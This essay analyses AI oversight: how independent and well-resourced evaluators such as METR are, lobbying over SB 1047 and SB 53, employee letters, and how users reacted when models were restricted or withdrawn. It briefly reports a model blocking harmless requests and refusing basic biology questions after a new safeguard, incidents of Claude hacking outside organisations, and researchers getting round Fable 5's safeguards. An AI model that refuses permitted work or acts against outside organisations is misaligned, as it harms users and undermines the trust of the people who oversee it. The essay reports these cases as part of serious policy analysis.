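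The argument's strength depends on the rule. Publishing a safety policy takes some staff time, whereas requiring a licence before every release could delay each one by months. China also regulates its developers, and since August 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the state. These rules are mostly about political content, so they may slow research less than a safety licence would. But DeepSeek was subject to them when it released the model that OpenAI cited as evidence of China's progress.

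A company's other positions on China help show whether it means what it says. Amodei points out that Anthropic supports controls on exports to China and refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Export controls mainly hurt chip sellers and Chinese competitors, so an AI developer loses little by supporting them, but it loses revenue by turning away customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, adds that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning about a narrow lead, unless it thinks the controls speed up China's own chip industry.

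Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI company employees have signed a petition acknowledging that competition keeps any single developer from slowing down alone. For them, this is a reason to want an international arrangement.

### Too few experts and no legal powers

Some critics think evaluators are too weak. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have state powers, while METR would be there only with Anthropic's permission.

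Gyges is right about the legal position, and METR has never claimed otherwise. It has described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits. The complaint about staffing also has some basis. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The companies METR tests are presumably competing for the same people.

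Others doubt METR's methods. Its best-known graph shows the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person needs for the task. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work in several ways, including that very few of them punish mistakes. This criticism matters a great deal to anyone using the graph to forecast the future of AI, but less to METR's investigations of whether a company followed its own safety procedures, which depend more on access to records than on a benchmark.

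### Shared funders and friends

Bass (2026), a Substack author, claimed in a post on X that Anthropic had built a "regulatory capture machine". He argued that METR couldn't afford to let Anthropic fail because the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, the main funder of a network of AI safety groups that includes METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post drew nearly five million views, but did not verify its claims.

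Bass values the shares at more than $7.7 billion. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Since 0.8% of $965 billion is about $7.7 billion, Bass appears to have reported the upper limit as the actual value.

It is also unclear how much of this money reaches METR. METR names many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz. However, it mentions "many others" and pooled funds whose donors it doesn't identify. METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Bass's statement that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is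 therefore false if he means it literally and unproven if he means indirect funding.

His theory is also hard to test. He argues that the network profits from fear of AI and that it has too much to lose by hurting Anthropic, so he could cite a harsh METR report as evidence for the first claim or a mild one as evidence for the second.

The personal ties are better documented. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025 (Fortune (2025)). Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, now works on METR's technical staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR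 to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) uses similar connections to argue that METR puts the world ahead of Americans. METR is an American non-profit that mainly tests American companies' models, so critics evidently can call an overseer an outsider even when it isn't foreign.

METR's publications are better evidence of whether it is biased than its friendships are. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to publish these criticisms.

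There is also evidence that METR was lenient with AI companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It let them drop out quietly and challenged redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment.

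Dependence on access may therefore be a bigger problem than dependence on donors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three cover Chinese models that their developers had released for anyone to download. The list includes no test of an American model done without the developer's cooperation.

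### The Foundation for Freedom Online's attack

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published by the Foundation for Freedom Online on 21 September 2026, contains the most developed version of the ideological objection. The Foundation, an American group founded by former State Department official Mike Benz, campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. It argues that the people who once tried to police social media are moving into AI. It says that safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators with more power, including some embedded in AI companies.

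Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who it says once advocated special censorship measures against Donald Trump. Ovadya did propose restrictions in a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board, including delaying Trump's posts by seven days, having experts review them, and asking people comprehension questions before they could see material that broke the rules. But Facebook had already suspended Trump, and Ovadya offered these measures, which would have let Trump say more than the suspension did, as alternatives to banning him or simply restoring his account.

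In 2023, OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on applications for ten $100,000 grants. The grants funded experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, including, as the Foundation says, rules on what chatbots may say about public figures. Ovadya's role did not involve inspecting AI companies, so it is weak evidence about evaluators.

The Foundation also objects that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. Both facts are correct. METR and RAND shared philanthropic funding for AI evaluation in 2024, and $328 million of RAND's $514 million in receipts that fiscal year (64%) came from the federal government, according to Legis1. But much of that federal money was for defence and homeland security research, and RAND receiving it does not make METR a government body. A critic worried about government influence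 could make a better case from METR's website, which lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a funder and discloses a small contract with the European AI Office.

The Foundation says METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, but her views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether a test of an AI model is sound. The claim that AI companies "commission" evaluations is misleading if it implies payment, because METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments.

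METR does not appear to have replied to the Foundation directly. In general, it answers doubts about its independence with its conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

The Foundation's most reasonable concern is that people who define a danger may gain influence if others believe them, and that the same small group of specialists is now a candidate to oversee the companies. This would be a problem even if nobody could object to their backgrounds or politics. But it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger, and neither does the Foundation's comparison with social media.

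Gyges and the Foundation both reject METR, but they want opposite things. Gyges complains that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. Giving METR legal powers would address that complaint, but would make METR more threatening to the Foundation.

### Keeping rivals out, and the fight over SB 1047

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In this version, a large developer asks for expensive rules because it can afford to comply with them and start-ups can't.

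This can happen even if nobody plans it. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of apps out of Google's Play Store and halved the number of new ones. A law that exempts small companies should do less of this damage.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, mainly covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would still hurt start-ups, because many build on models that large developers publish openly, and legal liability might make those developers stop publishing them.

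Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is evidence against the idea that the largest companies wanted to use it against smaller rivals. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress rather than from a state. After Anthropic asked for changes, legislators dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

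Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

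California still regulated the companies that opposed SB 1047, but the law it passed, SB 53, relies mainly on what they disclose about themselves. It does not require the annual outside audit that the earlier bill would have introduced.

### Protecting secrets

AI developers also worry about what inspectors might reveal. A copy of a leading model, or a description of how to train one, would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. An evaluator that works with several companies could accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

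This is a good argument against careless inspection, and evaluators have tried to answer it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have information about unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codenames. This should make leaks in conversation less likely, but this is METR's own account of its precautions, and a determined spy might still get past them.

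Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers could still have to judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the arrangement also falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

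### What the companies do

Companies have responded to regulation in very different ways, and a company can often gain commercially from its response whatever it thinks of the regulator.

| Response | Example | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 | An easier way to show that they follow EU law |
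| Lobby | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Lower costs and less legal risk |
| Fund election campaigns | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with over $100 million | Lighter rules for companies they own shares in |
| Litigate | xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data | Keeping information from competitors |
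| Withhold a product | Meta kept a new Llama model out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation | Avoiding penalties and putting pressure on regulators |
| Ask for regulation | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 | It already published much of what the law requires |

Campaign money has gone to both opponents and supporters of AI oversight. Leading the Future opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

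Companies that face the same EU law responded differently to the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign and called the code an overreach, but took part in METR's risk assessment a few months later. Meta could leave that assessment quietly, and METR had no power to fine it, so Meta may object less to being examined than to losing control over the consequences.

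Anthropic has the most mixed record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic had also given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing the bill would be better than doing nothing. Amodei replied to Calvin by citing, among other things, Anthropic's support for SB 53, its delayed release of a model called Mythos and its clash with the US Department of War.

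Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outside organisations were due to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. The letter was an excuse rather than blame shifting, because the company disputed the cause of the incidents without questioning anyone's right to investigate. Anthropic also brought in METR to examine four of the incidents. On this record, the company seems more willing to let outsiders examine its work than to give them the power to stop it.

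### Employees as a separate audience

Employees know more about AI than the general public does. They may also own shares in their company, and they can resign, which gives them unusual influence over its leaders.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him.

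The board was OpenAI's own governing body, so its removal of Altman was not an outside intervention, even though most of the directors who voted for it were not employees. The staff's response still looks like a rally behind a leader under attack, but they also had other reasons to object. The board explained very little, and Tyler's research on fair procedure suggests that staff would resent this. Many employees were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, the rest may have found it awkward to refuse. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

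In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the ability to slow development in case it became necessary, and were not calling for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

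A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories. Almost half (533) are from Anthropic, which is much smaller than Google or Meta. Another 330 are from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them saw a risk in signing.

An OpenAI employee could have signed both the 2023 and 2026 letters without disagreeing with management, so the letters do not show that staff went from defending their boss to calling in outsiders against him. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the 2026 letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, while the 330 who signed in 2026 were a small minority of the company's several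 thousand staff.

Cases where staff openly disagree with their employers are more informative. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Earlier that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about risks. Six withheld their names, according to The Hill. An overseer can evidently find allies inside these companies. It is unclear from the small number of signatories how many others agreed but kept quiet, much as Galtung could not tell how many white Rhodesians opposed their government.

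Outside pressure has also united employees of competing companies. In early 2026 the Department of War penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the military use of its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter supporting such limits, while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the deal Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies and wrote that they wanted to build solidarity.

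This resembles a rally effect more than the 2023 letter does, because outside pressure on a competitor led people to support that competitor. But many signatories probably already opposed the military uses in question, so they may have been objecting to what the government wanted rather than to its interference.

### Telling resistance to outsiders from self-interest

When a foreign regulator makes an expensive demand, a company may object because the regulator is an outsider or because of the cost, and it may behave the same way in either case. Measuring the source effect, or how much the company's response depends on who makes the demand, would distinguish the two motives, though real disputes allow only rough comparisons.

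xAI provides one such comparison. It accepted the EU's safety chapter but rejected other parts of the same code, including the copyright rules. It then sued California over disclosure of training data. So xAI accepted one demand from a foreign authority and fought a different one from its home country. This pattern suggests that it cared more about the content of the rules than about who made them. One company and two regulators are not much evidence, but a general dislike of foreign interference would not have predicted this.

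European companies have also resisted European rules. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral joined dozens of other companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of its AI law for two years. It signed the EU's code later that month. Mistral's objection can't have been that the law was foreign. If American companies oppose the same provisions for the same reasons, nationality probably explains little of their opposition.

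A conjoint experiment with AI company employees could measure more directly how the inspector's nationality and the length of a test affect opposition. Suppose 40% of employees reject a one-week safety test by a US agency, 45% reject the same test by an EU agency, and 70% reject a three-month test by the US agency. Switching to the EU agency would then raise opposition by five percentage points, while lengthening the test would raise it by 30. The experiment would also have to include managers, because they decide whether to let the inspector in.

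Internal documents would also help distinguish resistance to outsiders from blame shifting in defence of profit. If executives publicly denied an evaluator's right to run a test but privately called it harmless but expensive, they would be shifting blame to protect profit. Refusing a test they privately welcomed and would have paid for themselves, because a particular regulator had demanded it, would be much better evidence of resistance to outsiders. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to release such documents, though usually years after the dispute.

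## How users respond when an AI model is restricted or withdrawn

A company can negotiate with a regulator, but its users often learn about a restriction only when the product stops working. Their reaction still matters to an oversight body, because angry users may encourage the company to resist, and those who get around the restriction make it less effective.

The four episodes below differ in who intervened and how much users lost. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o without outside pressure, so that episode gives an idea of how angry users become when they have no regulator to blame.

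| Episode | Who acted, and the stated reason | Warning to users | What users did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority, over privacy | None | Looked for ways round the block | Coding records, Google searches, use of Tor |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI, to introduce a newer model | Almost none | Protested, and got the model back within days | Social media posts |
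| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, over national security | None | Complained and asked for refunds | Press reports |
| Pentagon dispute, February–March 2026 | US Department of War, because Anthropic kept limits on military use | Days of news coverage, and consumers lost nothing | Downloaded Claude | App store rankings |

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after telling people more about how it used their data, giving them a way to object and adding an age check.

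Some Italians objected to the Garante's ban, including the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who called it disproportionate. The Garante was external to OpenAI, but it was Italy's own regulator, so the objectors were not reacting to foreign interference.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

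That figure covers only new software releases by developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change, nor did any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.5 points. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the true fall could be from a tenth to nine-tenths of the average. The researchers also ran eight tests for those two days, four on each group of developers. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1-0.95^8\approx 0.34$. This concern is weaker because releases were their preferred measure of output.

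They also concluded that the fall came mainly from developers with 15 followers or fewer. But the estimated fall was 1.1 points both for those developers and for developers with more followers. It was statistically significant only for those with fewer followers, and treating that as evidence of a difference between the groups is the mistake Gelman and Stern warned about.

*Beyond Code* (2025) measured productivity differently and estimated an immediate fall of 8.7% in Italy. It notes that people who bypassed the ban still count as banned, which makes the average effect look smaller. If a quarter of Italian users had carried on as normal, an average fall of 8.7% would mean 11.6% among the rest. Others could switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, which still worked in Italy, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

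Many Italians apparently looked for a way round the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a combination of other EU countries, weighted to match Italy's earlier trends. After the ban, Italians searched Google more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. They also used Tor, free software that hides a user's location, more than before. The researchers suspect that developers released less software in those two days because they were busy getting back to ChatGPT.

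Using a VPN to get around a restriction doesn't show what someone thinks of the regulator. A programmer with a deadline might have agreed with the Garante about privacy and turned on a VPN anyway. The Italian evidence comes from coding records and search data, which contain no opinions. It shows that people can get around a national block within days, but it shows very little about whether they resent it.

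### OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days Sam Altman acknowledged them and brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from X for 6–14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and labelled its content with ten codes. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the companion Rui and felt that he could not exist without GPT-4o. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten codes.

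Lai then asked whether losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Lai used a computer to search each post for words about lost choice and for words about users' rights, consent or control. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai considers this consistent with reactance but stresses that it is only an association.

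The stronger version of the finding depends on very few posts. Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 used rights language. Another 41 posts said explicitly that OpenAI had removed a choice but used no coercive words. Only six of these (14.6%) used rights language, a rate no higher than among posts that barely mentioned choice or didn't mention it. The confidence intervals also assume that every post is independent, although a few prolific users could have written many of them.

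Another problem is that the two word lists describe parts of the same complaint, even though they had no terms in common. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on her is already complaining about how it treated her, so it is unsurprising if she also mentions consent.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main theme of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But people who post about a chatbot on X in Japanese may also differ in other ways from those who post in English, and the study did not adjust for this.

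Naito coded the posts and compared the results with codes from GPT-5, which is an odd choice of second coder because the posts complain about GPT-5. The reported kappa of 0.82 also seems too high. The coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so they agreed on 82%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would lower the figure to roughly 0.70.

According to its subtitle, the paper examines how attachment affects people's acceptance of regulation, but Naito never measured anyone's view of regulation. Only seven of the 150 posts were mainly about issues such as how OpenAI runs its platform. The paper's conclusion that attachment leaves regulators less time to act may be right, but it is a prediction.

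Many users complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. Each model completed every conversation five times, and another AI system scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

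The users may still be right. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o for most of them, and the test could not reproduce a relationship built over many months. An automated judge may also miss the warmth or humour that people valued. Still, the result suggests that users can experience a change in safety behaviour as a loss of personality. If a regulator had required better crisis detection, the same complaints might have looked like backlash against the regulator.

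In January 2026, OpenAI announced with about two weeks' notice that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The notice may have reduced the shock, but thousands of users protested again.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

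CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone the same day. American users therefore lost access to models their government had not forbidden them to use.

The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the weakness only verbally. It called the weakness narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

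Anthropic answered the charge and accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, so it was not shifting blame. It wanted the government to use a transparent and fair legal process, much as Tyler's research would suggest. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, but this came from its own testing, and it had a lot of money at stake.

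Anthropic may also have been less surprised than its customers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The government suggested the order could be temporary. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. A user who believed him had less reason to look for another product or organise a protest.

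Much of what we know about users' reactions comes from news stories about individuals. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) introduced Anthropic's statement with "Well this is nuts". Other customers wanted their money back. Many had upgraded their subscriptions to try Fable 5, according to the Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* (VTC News). Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Some Americans said they had received nothing, while customers in the EU had more success because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days.

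These customers sought refunds from Anthropic rather than the US government. They didn't necessarily blame Anthropic for the withdrawal, since only the company could refund them. But their response shows how an outside order can damage a company's relations with its customers instead of rallying them behind the company.

### Reactions abroad and the return of Fable 5

European officials treated the order as a problem of dependence on the United States. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to El Periódico's *La Comisión Europea reivindica la "soberanía tecnológica" tras la orden de EEUU* (2026). He also warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Commission had already proposed laws earlier that month to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology.

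European researchers agreed about the problem but not the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He would have Europe secure access through contracts, offering investment in data centres and threatening trade measures.

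This was hostility to the intervener, the most common reaction in the research on sanctions. It did not help the target much. If Europeans respond to American controls by buying European models, Anthropic loses customers because of an order it opposed. Röttger's contracts would be better for Anthropic, but they too would be meant to protect Europe from the next order.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

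Anthropic became more cooperative after the order, at least officially. It may have decided that the government had a point, or simply wanted its product back. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open conflict with the government could have disrupted the sale.

The settlement's new safeguard blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Users complained about this, and some reported that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind reran its tests and found that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified those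 scores.

Anthropic then let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and planned to charge them for each use after 7 July. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, notes that this time Anthropic made the decision, not the government. The company later extended subscribers' access until 12 July.

The government and then Anthropic restricted Fable 5 within a month, but comparing the complaints about each restriction is a weak test of the source effect because the circumstances differed. The government's order led to a complete withdrawal, while Anthropic's limit left the model available to anyone who would pay. By July users had also had more time to build Fable 5 into their work. The complaints after 1 July are particularly hard to interpret because people often objected in the same post to a safeguard that Anthropic built to satisfy the government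 and a price that Anthropic set on its own.

### The Pentagon dispute and the App Store

Ordinary users kept their access to Claude throughout Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Department of War, or Pentagon. The company had refused to drop limits that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon announced that it would label the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued in March.

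Claude reached the top of the free chart in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, but most of its climb came before the government's penalty. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimates that Claude was just outside the top 100 at the end of January and in the top 20 for most of February. It was sixth on Wednesday 25 February and fourth on Thursday, when the dispute was already in the news but the government had not yet acted. A public rally in response to the penalty could therefore explain only the last few places. Those places may require many more downloads than the first ninety, so the penalty could still have had a large effect.

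Even if it did, the episode is weak evidence about safety oversight, because a safety regulator usually wants more limits on a model than its developer does. Here the government wanted fewer limits, and Anthropic defended them. Someone who downloaded Claude to support Anthropic may have been supporting the kind of restraint a safety regulator would ask for, and might be equally pleased to see a regulator impose it on another company.

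### Testing the rival explanations

Attachment explains much of the GPT-4o protest but little of the reaction to the Fable order. GPT-4o had been available for well over a year, long enough for people to build a relationship with it, while Fable 5 had been out for three days. Fable 5's users mostly complained about money, limits and blocked requests, as one would expect from people who had lost a useful tool.

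A simpler explanation, which fits the cases of Italy, GPT-4o and Fable 5, is that users were reacting to losing access. It explains the searches for VPNs in Italy without assuming that users resented the Garante, and it explains the GPT-4o protests, which involved no regulator. It cannot explain the downloads in February, because nobody outside the government and its contractors had lost access to Claude.

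Those downloads could reflect dislike of the government. Many Americans opposed Trump before his dispute with Anthropic, and installing a free app is an easy way to express that. If this was the main reason, Tomz and Weeks's work on partisan reactions to foreign interference suggests that Claude should have gained most among his opponents, but chart positions don't show users' politics. Another test would be whether downloads jumped again in mid-June, when the same government acted against the same company and Claude's other models were still available.

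Anger at OpenAI probably mattered too. Late on Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% that day and by another 51% on Saturday. It also estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. People who only wanted to support Anthropic could have installed Claude without uninstalling ChatGPT, so the uninstalls suggest that many people wanted to punish OpenAI. But the announcement came too late on Friday to explain most of that day's increase in Claude downloads.

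Publicity can raise downloads even among people who take no side. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February, and by the end of the month the Pentagon dispute had kept it in the headlines for days. Someone who had never heard of Claude might have tried it out of curiosity. The Fable order could have had a similar effect, since it made public that the US government considered the model unusually powerful. After Fable 5 returned, a joke post that circulated widely on Reddit invited users to find out what the government had been so worried about.

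Product improvements can also change users' opinions when there is no dispute. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit posts before and after the release of several AI models. Around the release of Claude 4 in 2025, the share of positive posts rose by 5.3 percentage points and that of negative posts fell by 10.5 points. The study links this to Claude Code, a programming tool that became generally available at the same time. Anthropic also released new models in February 2026, so a better product could account for some of Claude's climb that month.

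No single explanation covers all four episodes. The timing of Claude's February downloads suggests that publicity or product improvements were already increasing them before the government acted, and that the penalty and anger at OpenAI then added to the increase. The available figures are too crude to show how much each factor contributed.

Comparing the withdrawal of Fable 5 with the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models might help isolate the effect of losing a model people already use. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, so most people had to wait for a product they had never used. If users complained much less about the delay than about the withdrawal, regulators would have a reason to act before a release rather than after it. But the two companies' customers may differ, and a delay attracts less news coverage than a sudden shutdown, so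 these factors could also explain a difference in complaints.

### Why rankings and hashtags miss typical users

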